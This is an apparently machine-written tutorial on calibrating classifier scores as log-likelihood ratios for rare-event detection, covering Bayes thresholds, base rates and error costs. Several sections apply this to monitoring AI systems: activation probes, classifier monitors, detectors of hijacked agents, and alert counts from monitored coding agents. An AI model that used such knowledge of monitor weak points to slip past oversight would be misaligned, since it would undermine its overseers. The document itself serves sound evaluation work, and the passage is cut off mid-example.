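# Calibrating classifier scores as likelihood ratios for rare-event detection under unequal error costs

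## Scores, thresholds and the difficulty of rare events

Calibrating a classifier's scores as likelihood ratios means converting them to a scale that measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is present than if it is absent. Statisticians, speaker-recognition engineers and forensic scientists developed the method. It matters most when the event is rare and missing it is much more or much less harmful than raising a false alarm, as in screening for disease, detecting intruders in computer networks and monitoring AI systems for misuse.

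A detector examines cases, such as patients, network connections or conversations with a chatbot, one at a time and gives each a numerical score. The more a case resembles what the detector is meant to find, the higher its score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every case whose score reaches it. Cases in which the event is present are called targets, and all others are called non-targets. In AI monitoring, they are usually called harmful and harmless.

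The scale of a detector's raw scores depends on its design. *Classifier Calibration* (Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio, 2021), a study of threat scores in computer security, gives the example of two classifiers that assign scores of 3.5 and 17.4 to the same observation. Neither score means anything on its own, and comparing or adding them makes no sense because they are on different scales.

A detector can flag a non-target, which is a false alarm, or fail to flag a target, which is a miss. The false-alarm rate (FPR, for false-positive rate) is the share of non-targets flagged, and the miss rate (FNR, for false-negative rate) is the share of targets missed. The detection rate (TPR, for true-positive rate) is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting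 the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Engineers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to rank targets above non-targets. Calibration concerns whether a score's numerical value matches the quantity it is supposed to represent. Doubling every score would change the values but not the AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same.

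A tester can measure the two error rates on any collection of labelled cases, whatever proportion of them are targets. The person acting on the flags needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on the error rates and on the base rate, or prior, which is the share of all cases that are targets.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The link between these quantities is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when probabilities take the form of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. For any piece of evidence E, the rule is:

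posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(target | E) / P(non-target | E) = [P(target) / P(non-target)] × [P(E | target) / P(E | non-target)]

The prior odds come from the base rate, before anyone looks at the case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence given a target, divided by its probability given a non-target. The posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

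Turing's Second World War paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset in 2015) calls this the factor principle and illustrates it with invented mortality figures. One man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of other causes. If a man died in bed, the prior odds of heart failure, 1/4, are multiplied by the likelihood ratio, (2/3)/(1/4) = 8/3, to give posterior odds of 2/3, or a probability of 40%. Counts give the same answer. Of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 die of other causes, 12 of them in bed. Heart failure therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 deaths in bed, or 40%.

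Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. An LLR of zero means that the evidence is equally probable for targets and non-targets, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Positive values favour the target, negative values count against it, and each increase of about 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten. Turing worked in logarithms because codebreaking could require multiplying thousands of factors. His unit was the deciban, a tenth of a power of ten, equal to about 0.23 on the natural scale. In the same example he added that the dead man's father had also died of heart failure (3.8 decibans) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (10 decibans). With the 4.3 decibans for dying in bed, the total is 18.1. Subtracting 6 for the prior odds leaves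 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. As Turing stated, adding the values is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both among targets and among non-targets.

### One harmful case in 100,000

Suppose that one in 100,000 conversations with a chatbot is harmful, and that a detector flags 90% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones. A flag is then 0.90/0.01 = 90 times as probable for a harmful conversation as for a harmless one, so it has a likelihood ratio of 90 and an LLR of 4.5. By most standards, this is strong evidence of harm.

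The prior odds, however, are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives posterior odds of about 0.0009, or a precision of about 0.09%. In natural logarithms, this is −11.5 + 4.5 = −7.0. Of ten million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so a reviewer would read about 1,100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

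If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.05% while the detection rate stays at 90%, the likelihood ratio of a flag rises to 1,800 and the LLR to 7.5. The same ten million conversations then produce about 5,000 false alarms, and the precision is 90/5,090, or about 1.8%. This is a twentyfold improvement, but more than 98% of the flags are still wrong. Such a false-alarm rate is realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries over one month of real use, and the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports the same figure for production traffic.

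Improving the detection rate instead would have achieved almost nothing. It cannot exceed 100%, so a perfect detection rate would multiply the likelihood ratio by only 1.11 and bring the precision from 0.09% to 0.10%. The false-alarm rate has no such limit, since halving it always roughly doubles the likelihood ratio of a flag. When targets are rare the odds that a flag is right come to roughly

base rate × detection rate / false-alarm rate

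and for half the flags to be right the false-alarm rate has to be about as small as the base rate itself. In the example that means about 9 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The table gives the precision of a detector with a detection rate of 90% at several base rates.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.05% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
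| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 64.3% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 15.3% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 47.4% |

Each column shows one detector at one threshold, and the AUROC is the same in every row. A developer who tests on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases sees only the figures in the top row.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 9,899,911 conversations pass without a flag, and only 10 of them, about one in a million, are harmful. But a conversation picked at random was already almost certain to be harmless, and the 10 that were missed are a tenth of all the harmful conversations.

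People who see such figures for the first time usually greatly overestimate the precision. Ignoring the base rate when interpreting a positive result is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

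A precision of 1.8% can be acceptable. If a miss costs a thousand times as much as a false alarm, it is well worth reading 55 harmless conversations to find a harmful one. The base rate and the two error costs determine the Bayes threshold, which is the LLR above which flagging has the lower expected cost. Comparing a case with that threshold requires the LLR of its own score, and the figure of 90 is only an average over everything the detector flags. The evidence may be much weaker than this average for the lowest-scoring flagged cases and much stronger for the highest-scoring ones.

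### From likelihood-ratio tests to forensic reports

Likelihood ratios were used to weigh evidence before computers existed. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* (2018), a review article, traces this use from the Dreyfus case, the treason prosecution of a French army officer at the end of the nineteenth century, to the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where Turing worked. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the central theorem that, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags a case when its likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value.

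In the 1950s engineers and psychologists used this result to build signal detection theory, which is where the ROC curve comes from. Their model problem was a radar operator deciding whether a blip is an aircraft or noise. The theory separates how well the operator can tell the two apart from how readily he reports an aircraft, and it gives the best reporting threshold in terms of the prior odds and the costs of error.

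Axelsson illustrated the problem of rare events in computer security with a hypothetical small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 come from an attack. Even with a perfect detection rate, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make only 66% of the alarms genuine. A detection rate of 70% would lower that share only to 58%. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that people lose faith in a device well before that, when about half its alarms are false. Several of the intrusion detectors for which Axelsson could find published results had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Axelsson acknowledged that the base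 rate was an assumption, but a moderately different rate would not make a detector usable if its false-alarm rate were a thousand times too high.

Work on speaker recognition contributed the practice of calibrating the scale of scores. A speaker recognition system compares two recordings and judges whether the same person is speaking in both. Its developers seldom know where it will be used. A bank that verifies callers and a police force that searches intercepted calls face different base rates and error costs, so a threshold suited to the bank would be wrong for the police. If the score is a calibrated LLR, each user can work out a threshold without retraining the system. In 2006 Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which measures the quality of such scores and penalises poor calibration as well as poor discrimination.

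Forensic scientists had a further reason to adopt the same scale: a likelihood ratio separates the strength of the findings from the prior odds of guilt. An expert who compares fibres, voices or DNA can assess how probable the findings are if the suspect is the source and if someone else is, but the prior odds depend on the rest of the case, which is for the court to assess. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a standard likelihood-ratio approach for nearly sixty European laboratories. The institute had used this approach in all its departments since 2010. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues note growing support for likelihood ratios in reports in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, and review how forensic researchers use Cllr to judge the automated systems that compute them.

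### Monitoring the traffic of AI systems

A company that runs a large language model has Axelsson's problem on a larger scale. Only a small share of conversations is harmful, and people can read only a tiny part of the total. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for interactions with the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their picture of reality. Each of the three severe forms occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the study estimates about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 68,000 of these, along with about a million harmless conversations.

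Other harms are rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in how the messages are measured can change the result considerably, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Misbehaviour by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, can be rarer still. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own agents' coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them in deliberate tests, and none raised an alert of the highest severity.

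Most of this monitoring uses two kinds of detector. One is the probe, a small classifier that reads the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. The simplest form, the linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) and averages these sums over the text to produce the score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the only extra computation is the probe's own small calculation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

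A language-model classifier is a second language model that reads the text itself. Developers can train a model for this purpose or prompt an existing one with the conversation and a description of what to look for. Such classifiers work better on unfamiliar material, but Kramár and colleagues point out that running one as capable as the monitored model on every interaction could double the cost. Many prompted classifiers return only yes or no, but the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes" or "true" can be used as a graded score. Neither this probability nor the output of a probe is automatically an LLR.

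Published tests of these detectors often hide the effect of the base rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of systems meant to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied the share. When they tested one of their own detectors at an attack rate of 2%, it had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. By Bayes' rule, a flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of about 4. The same flag would have a precision of about 80% on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, but about 0.004% if one session in 100,000 were an attack.

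Several recent evaluations therefore use measured error rates to calculate precision at assumed base rates. They include *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, and *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service. *SITO* uses the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals. Otherwise, any detector that happened to raise no false alarms in the test would appear to have 100% precision at every base rate.

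This correction is only as accurate as the false-alarm rate it uses, and that rate depends on which harmless cases the testers chose. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that closely resemble attacks, the same detector's precision varied between 3.9% and 11.7%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends that developers of defences against impersonation and fraud estimate the false-alarm rate from the harmless traffic of the actual deployment, or adjust it to match. It also recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, because the true base rate is seldom known.

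## What makes a score a likelihood ratio

Judging a single case requires the likelihood ratio at its exact score, not the average over all flagged cases. Scores usually vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero, and the ratio uses densities (probabilities per unit of score) instead. It is the density of targets at that score divided by the density of non-targets there. Developers have to estimate this ratio from labelled cases and can get it badly wrong, so they need a way to check whether a number reported as a log-likelihood ratio (LLR) really is one.

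### The self-consistency property

Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, define calibration by a single condition: the likelihood ratio of the likelihood ratio is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a detector reports an LLR of x for a case. If an analyst treats x as a new score and works out the LLR of that score, the answer must be x again:

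log [ p(x | target) / p(x | non-target) ] = x

or, equivalently,

p(x | target) = e^x × p(x | non-target)

At x = 0 the two densities are equal, and at x = 2.3 the density of targets is ten times that of non-targets. *Generalized fiducial factor* (2020), a study of forensic identification, expresses the condition in counts. If the data contain equal numbers of targets and non-targets, there should be three targets with a likelihood ratio of 3 for every non-target with that ratio.

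The derivation is short. Let x be the true LLR of a raw score s. Several raw scores may share the same x, and at each of them the density of targets is e^x times the density of non-targets, by the definition of x. Adding up the densities over all these scores keeps the proportion, and the two sums are the densities of x itself. (Moving from the scale of s to the scale of x stretches both densities by the same factor, which cancels.)

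I. J. Good's *Weight of Evidence* gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one time in three. A six has a likelihood ratio of (1/3)/(1/6) = 2 in favour of loading, and each of the other faces has one of 0.8. Someone who learns only that the likelihood ratio was 0.8 knows that the throw was not a six. That has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one, and the ratio of these is again 0.8. The likelihood ratio therefore gives as much information about whether the die is loaded as the face itself does.

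The condition would hold automatically, and so test nothing, if the analyst took both densities from the model that produced the LLRs. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer therefore compare the reported values with the frequencies observed in an independent set of labelled cases. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025) use the same condition as their formal definition of perfect calibration and trace the phrase to signal detection theory in the 1960s. The idea is older, and Good credits it to Turing in *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*.

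### What follows for non-targets

The densities of targets must add up to 1 over all values of x. By the self-consistency property, e^x × p(x | non-target) must also add up to 1. This sum is the average likelihood ratio of the non-targets, so that average is exactly 1 for any detector. With the fair die, it is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 1. Most non-targets have likelihood ratios well below 1, so a few must have very high ones to bring up the average.

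The property also limits how many there can be. Above an LLR of η, the density of non-targets is everywhere less than e^(−η) times the density of targets. Adding up both densities over this region gives

FPR(η) ≤ e^(−η) × TPR(η) ≤ e^(−η)

At most one non-target in 1,000 can have an LLR above 6.9, and at most one in 100,000 can have one above 11.5. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017), a work on clinical trials, calls this the universal bound. The bound holds whatever the shape of the distributions, and a developer can check it without any targets. If a detector reports LLRs above 6.9 for 50 out of 10,000 harmless conversations, when there should be at most about 10, its LLRs overstate the evidence. Passing the check proves much less, because a detector whose LLRs all understate the evidence would pass too.

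*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (Hajek and Kang, 2022) proves that either of the two distributions determines the other, and the ROC curve as well. In principle, a tester could therefore calculate the detection rate from harmless traffic alone, by adding up the likelihood ratios of the harmless cases above the threshold and dividing by the number of all harmless cases. In Hajek and Kang's simulations, an estimator built on this link was considerably more accurate than counting errors in each class separately, especially when one class was small, as it is with rare events. However, the method requires correct likelihood ratios, and a developer with few targets has the least assurance that they are correct.

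### The slope of the ROC curve

The slope of the ROC curve at a threshold c is the gain in detection rate per unit of added false-alarm rate. Lowering the threshold from c by a small amount h adds about h × p(c | target) to the detection rate and h × p(c | non-target) to the false-alarm rate, so the slope is p(c | target) / p(c | non-target), the likelihood ratio at c. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) states the same result with the slope written as the derivative d TPR / d FPR.

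The likelihood ratio of a flag, TPR/FPR, is a different slope, that of the straight line from the curve's lower left corner to the operating point. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, complain that medical authors have long confused the two. In their example, fasting blood sugar has a mean of 89.7 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 5.0 in healthy people, against 99.7 and 7.2 in people with diabetes. A result of 98 or more has a likelihood ratio of 12.0, but a result of exactly 98 has one of only 2.68. If one person in ten has diabetes, 57% of those at or above 98 have it, compared with 23% of those at exactly 98.

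When an operator thresholds the likelihood ratio itself, the strongest evidence comes first, so the slope of the ROC curve falls from left to right. This may not hold for a threshold on a raw score. In the blood-sugar model, the values of diabetics are more spread out, and below about 80 mg/dL a lower value is stronger evidence of diabetes, so no single threshold on blood sugar can match a threshold on the likelihood ratio. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) gives the condition under which the two kinds of threshold produce the same curve, which is that each likelihood ratio corresponds to one score. Calibration methods usually assume this by requiring that a higher score always mean a higher LLR.

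### Gaussian scores and the running example

If calibrated LLRs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) among non-targets, the self-consistency property leaves almost nothing else to choose. Let the non-targets have mean m and variance σ². Multiplying their density by e^x gives an exponent of

x − (x − m)²/2σ² = −(x − m − σ²)²/2σ² + (m + σ²/2)

The first term on the right describes a Gaussian with the same variance and a mean of m + σ². The second is a constant, and it has to be zero for the density of targets to add up to 1. Hence m = −σ²/2, and the targets' mean is +σ²/2. Writing μ for σ²/2:

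- among non-targets, the LLR has mean −μ and variance 2μ
- among targets, the LLR has mean +μ and variance 2μ

A single number, μ, determines both distributions. According to I. J. Good's *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Turing found this result in 1940 or 1941, when he wanted to predict how well a codebreaking procedure would work. Engineers published it in the 1950s in work on radar. Noé and colleagues add that μ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

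The running example is a detector whose raw scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both classes and means 3 apart, 0 for harmless conversations and 3 for harmful ones. The LLR of a raw score s is

LLR = [s² − (s − 3)²]/2 = 3s − 4.5

A typical harmless conversation, with a score of 0, has an LLR of −4.5. A typical harmful one, with a score of 3, has an LLR of +4.5, or a likelihood ratio of 90. The LLRs have a standard deviation of 3 in each class, so their variance is 9, which is twice 4.5, as the theorem requires.

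With a mean LLR of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, about one harmful conversation in 15 has a negative LLR. Good found this wide spread disturbing for radar. If the average evidence for a true hypothesis is a factor of 40, the factor is below about 2.5 in one case in six, and in about one case in 740 the evidence favours the wrong hypothesis by more than 100 to 1.

The spread also makes the average likelihood ratio of 1 hard to verify. In the running example, half of that average comes from the 0.135% of harmless conversations with LLRs above 4.5. The standard deviation of the likelihood ratio among harmless conversations is about 90, so even an average over 10,000 of them has a standard error of 0.9. *Optimality of the Half-Order Exponent in the Turing–Good Identities for Bayes Factors* (Okada, 2026) proposes a steadier check. The average square root of the likelihood ratio over non-targets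 must equal the average of the reciprocal of that square root over targets, and neither of the quantities being averaged can have a variance above 1. In the running example both averages are 0.32, and 10,000 cases would estimate either to within about 0.01. Unlike the first check, this one needs targets, and with 100 of them the standard error of their average is nearly 0.1.

The Gaussian model implies that the two error rates, plotted on suitably scaled axes, fall on a straight line with a slope of −1. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer did not expect real data to show this, but on 25 sets of speaker-recognition trials they measured an average slope of −0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The measurements covered error rates from 0.1% to 50%. A monitor looking for one case in 100,000 works at false-alarm rates far below 0.1%, where the shape of the tail has to be extrapolated.

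### Discrimination and calibration

A calibration formula such as 3s − 4.5 preserves the ranking of the scores, so it cannot make a detector better at telling targets from non-targets. In the running example, the AUROC is 0.983 before and after calibration.

Conversely, a detector can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the detector in the example reported twice the true LLR. A score of 3, which has a true LLR of 4.5, would be reported as an LLR of 9, implying a likelihood ratio of about 8,100 instead of 90. The AUROC would still be 0.983, but 0.135% of harmless conversations would have reported LLRs above 9, about eleven times as many as the universal bound allows.

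A detector that reports an LLR of 0 for every input is useless, yet it is perfectly calibrated. It satisfies the self-consistency property exactly because both classes always receive the same value. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) therefore argues against judging classifiers by calibration metrics, which ignore discrimination, and recommends proper scoring rules. These are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one, and they reflect both poor calibration and poor discrimination.

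An LLR therefore describes the evidence in a score, which may be less than the evidence in the case. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer stress that a more elaborate model might extract more evidence from the same recordings. So a probe and a language-model classifier can both be well calibrated and still give the same conversation different LLRs.

### Log-likelihood ratios and probabilities

Most classifiers report a probability. It is calibrated if, among the cases that receive a probability of 0.9, nine in ten are targets, and likewise for other values. Unlike an LLR, a calibrated probability depends on the base rate of targets. Its log-odds equal the LLR plus the log prior odds, so in the running example the same score corresponds to very different probabilities at different base rates.

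| Raw score | LLR | Likelihood ratio | Probability, base rate 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 98.9% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1,800 | 99.9% | 64% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 36,000 | over 99.9% | 97% | 27% |

Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, describes a diagnostic system trained at a specialist hospital, where referrals make a disease common, and then used by general practitioners, who see it far less often. The system's probabilities are too high for general practice. If patients with the disease look the same in both settings, and so do patients without it, the likelihood ratios still hold and only the threshold has to change.

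### Removing the training base rate

Developers of rare-event detectors seldom train on the natural mix of cases, because a sample with one target in 100,000 would be almost entirely non-targets. They use equal numbers of targets and non-targets, or keep all the targets and a random fraction of the non-targets. The classifier's probabilities then refer to this artificial mix. To get the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) for a case, convert its probability to log odds and subtract the log odds of a target in the training mix.

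The usual training objective is cross-entropy, which charges the classifier the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Let π be the share of targets in the training set, z an input and q the probability of a target that the classifier outputs for z. The expected loss at z is

−[ π p(z | target) log q + (1 − π) p(z | non-target) log(1 − q) ]

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero shows that the loss is lowest when

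q / (1 − q) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(z | target) / p(z | non-target)]

The best possible output is thus the posterior probability at the training base rate, and

LLR = log [ q / (1 − q) ] − log [ π / (1 − π) ]

With equal numbers of targets and non-targets, the last term is zero, so the classifier's log-odds are already the LLR. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), from the ATLAS experiment at CERN, uses this under the name "likelihood ratio trick". Training with other proper scoring rules, such as squared error, also works.

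Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, and it gives a new conversation a 0.9 probability of being harmful. That probability corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by the training odds of 1 to 10 gives a likelihood ratio of 90, or an LLR of 4.5. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful in deployment, the same likelihood ratio gives a 0.09% probability of harm, a thousandth of the classifier's 90%.

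*Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) applies the same division to infer what a phone's owner was doing. It first corrects the classifier's probabilities for over- or under-confidence, then converts them to odds and divides by the ratio of the two classes in the training set. Speaker-recognition engineers often build the correction into the training objective, so that the system outputs LLRs directly. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes this practice and warns that if the objective gives the classes different weights, the weights determine the built-in base rate. If the developer above had counted each harmful conversation ten times, the effective training odds would have been even, and subtracting the log of 1/10 would have inflated every likelihood ratio tenfold.

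The proof in *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference* (2021) assumes unlimited training data and a classifier that can represent any function. Real networks meet neither condition and tend to be overconfident, so the estimate from the subtraction usually needs to be calibrated with fitting methods as well. The subsampling also has to be random within each class. If a developer keeps only the harmless conversations that an earlier filter flagged as suspicious, the distribution of harmless inputs changes, and subtracting a constant cannot correct for that.

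### Which targets and which non-targets

An LLR compares two populations, so it can't be interpreted until both are specified. *From understanding to justifying* explains that in forensic voice comparison, the alternative to the suspect is a different speaker from the relevant population. The LLR can change a great deal depending on whether that population is all adults or only men with the same regional accent.

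In monitoring, the choice of harmless population matters most at high scores. Suppose that 1% of the harmless conversations in the running example are crime fiction, with scores centred on 2 rather than 0. Including them lowers the likelihood ratio from 90 to 59 at a score of 3, and from about 36,000 to 1,200 at a score of 5, where almost all the harmless conversations are fiction. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the probability of harm at a score of 5 drops from 27% to 1.2%, even though the detector and the harmful conversations are unchanged. Leaving fiction out of the calibration data would therefore overstate the likelihood ratio about thirtyfold at a score of 5, but only about 1.5-fold at a score of 3.

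The conditions of the case matter in the same way. According to the *Commentary on* two studies of firearms comparison, likelihood ratios from a model trained on pooled conditions can differ substantially from those of a model that matches the conditions of the case. In voice comparison, a well-calibrated system gives LLRs closer to zero when the questioned recording is short. A monitor that uses the same score-to-LLR conversion for two-line exchanges and day-long agent sessions also pools conditions, so its LLRs may be correct on average but wrong for each kind of session.

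The choice of target population requires the same care. If the harmful examples come from a company's own testers, the LLR measures how much more a conversation resembles the testers' attempts than ordinary traffic, and real attackers may write quite differently.

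## Turning base rate and error costs into a threshold

A calibrated log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures the evidence in a case, but the operator still has to decide how much evidence justifies acting, given the base rate and the costs of the two errors. Let C_miss be the cost of missing a target and C_fa the cost of flagging a non-target, and suppose for now that correct decisions have zero cost.

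### The Bayes threshold

Take a case that, given its score, has a probability p of being a target. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa. Flagging is at least as cheap when

p × C_miss ≥ (1 − p) × C_fa, or p/(1 − p) ≥ C_fa/C_miss

The odds on the left are the posterior odds, which by Bayes' rule equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Writing π for the base rate, taking logarithms and moving the prior odds to the other side gives the rule:

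flag when LLR ≥ η, where η = log(C_fa/C_miss) − log[π/(1 − π)]

The number η is the Bayes threshold. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (Brümmer and de Villiers, 2011), a guide to software for calibrating speaker-recognition scores, derives it in this form. Each tenfold fall in the base rate of a rare event raises η by about 2.3, and each tenfold rise in the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm lowers it by the same amount. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the base-rate term contributes about 11.5, so a miss has to cost about 100,000 times as much as a false alarm before the two terms cancel and any evidence in favour of the target is enough to justify a detection.

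A case exactly at the threshold has a probability of C_fa/(C_fa + C_miss) of being a target. This probability is the break-even posterior, and it depends only on the costs. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the break-even posterior is 1/101, so the operator should flag a case even when it is nearly 99% certain to be harmless.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example in which the costs differ from case to case. A card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because this annoys the customer. If it approves the purchase, it loses the whole amount if the purchase is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if legitimate. With these figures, the company should refuse a $100 purchase when the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $10,000 purchase when it is above 2.1%. The company can use the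 same calibrated score for both purchases because only the cost term in η changes.

Correct decisions are not free in this example, so each error cost is the difference in cost between the wrong decision and the correct one. C_miss is the cost of approving a fraudulent purchase minus the cost of refusing it, which is $120 for a $100 purchase. C_fa is the cost of refusing a legitimate purchase minus the cost of approving it, which is $22. The threshold depends on these two costs only through their ratio.

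People easily get such differences wrong by measuring costs from different starting points. Elkan criticises the costs published with a well-known set of loan applications, which assign the bank a cost of 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for turning away a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for correct decisions. Turning someone away has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is, so it cannot cost 1 for a customer who would have repaid and 0 for one who would have defaulted. This mistake doesn't change the threshold, since the two differences are still 5 and 1, but it makes the bank's total profit or loss wrong. Double counting does change the threshold, because a developer who enters the harm from a missed case as a cost, and again as a benefit of catching it, doubles C_miss and lowers η by 0.7.

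### The effective base rate

The average cost per case, over everything the detector examines, is

π × C_miss × FNR + (1 − π) × C_fa × FPR

where FNR is the miss rate and FPR the false-alarm rate. The formula has three parameters besides the error rates, but dividing it by a positive constant does not change which of two thresholds, or which of two detectors, is cheaper. Dividing by π × C_miss + (1 − π) × C_fa leaves

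π̃ × FNR + (1 − π̃) × FPR, where π̃ = π × C_miss / [π × C_miss + (1 − π) × C_fa]

The single number π̃ is the effective base rate, which Brümmer and de Villiers call the effective prior. It is the base rate at which someone who thought both errors equally bad would make the same decisions. The relation is simpler in odds: the effective odds are the prior odds multiplied by the cost ratio, C_miss/C_fa. The Bayes threshold is the negative logarithm of the effective odds,

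η = −log[π̃/(1 − π̃)]

so every combination of base rate and costs with the same π̃ leads to the same threshold. A base rate of 1 in 100 with a cost ratio of 10 gives effective odds of about 1 to 10, and so does a base rate of 1 in 100,000 with a cost ratio of 10,000.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has evaluated speaker recognition systems since 1996, has to choose such a combination to rank them. For the 2008 evaluation, NIST (2008) set the cost of a miss at 10, the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the base rate at 0.01. The effective base rate is 0.1/1.09, or about 0.092, and η is about 2.3. According to Brümmer and de Villiers, this operating point had been in force since 1997. For the main test in 2010, NIST (2010) made the two costs equal and lowered the base rate to 0.001. With equal costs, the effective base rate is also 0.001, and η rose to 6.9.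 These base rates describe an imagined application, and NIST warns in a footnote to the 2010 plan that the figure is "definitely not the same" as the share of targets in the test recordings.

The effective odds had fallen a hundredfold, tenfold from the costs and tenfold from the base rate. A team whose LLRs were well calibrated around 6.9 only had to move its threshold. Brümmer and de Villiers recall that participants did not at first know how to calibrate their systems for the new operating point, and that the organisers underestimated how many test cases it required.

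### Error rates in the running example

In the running example, the LLR of a raw score s is 3s − 4.5. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and that a miss costs as much as 10,000 false alarms. Then

η = log(1/10,000) + log(99,999) = −9.21 + 11.51 = 2.30

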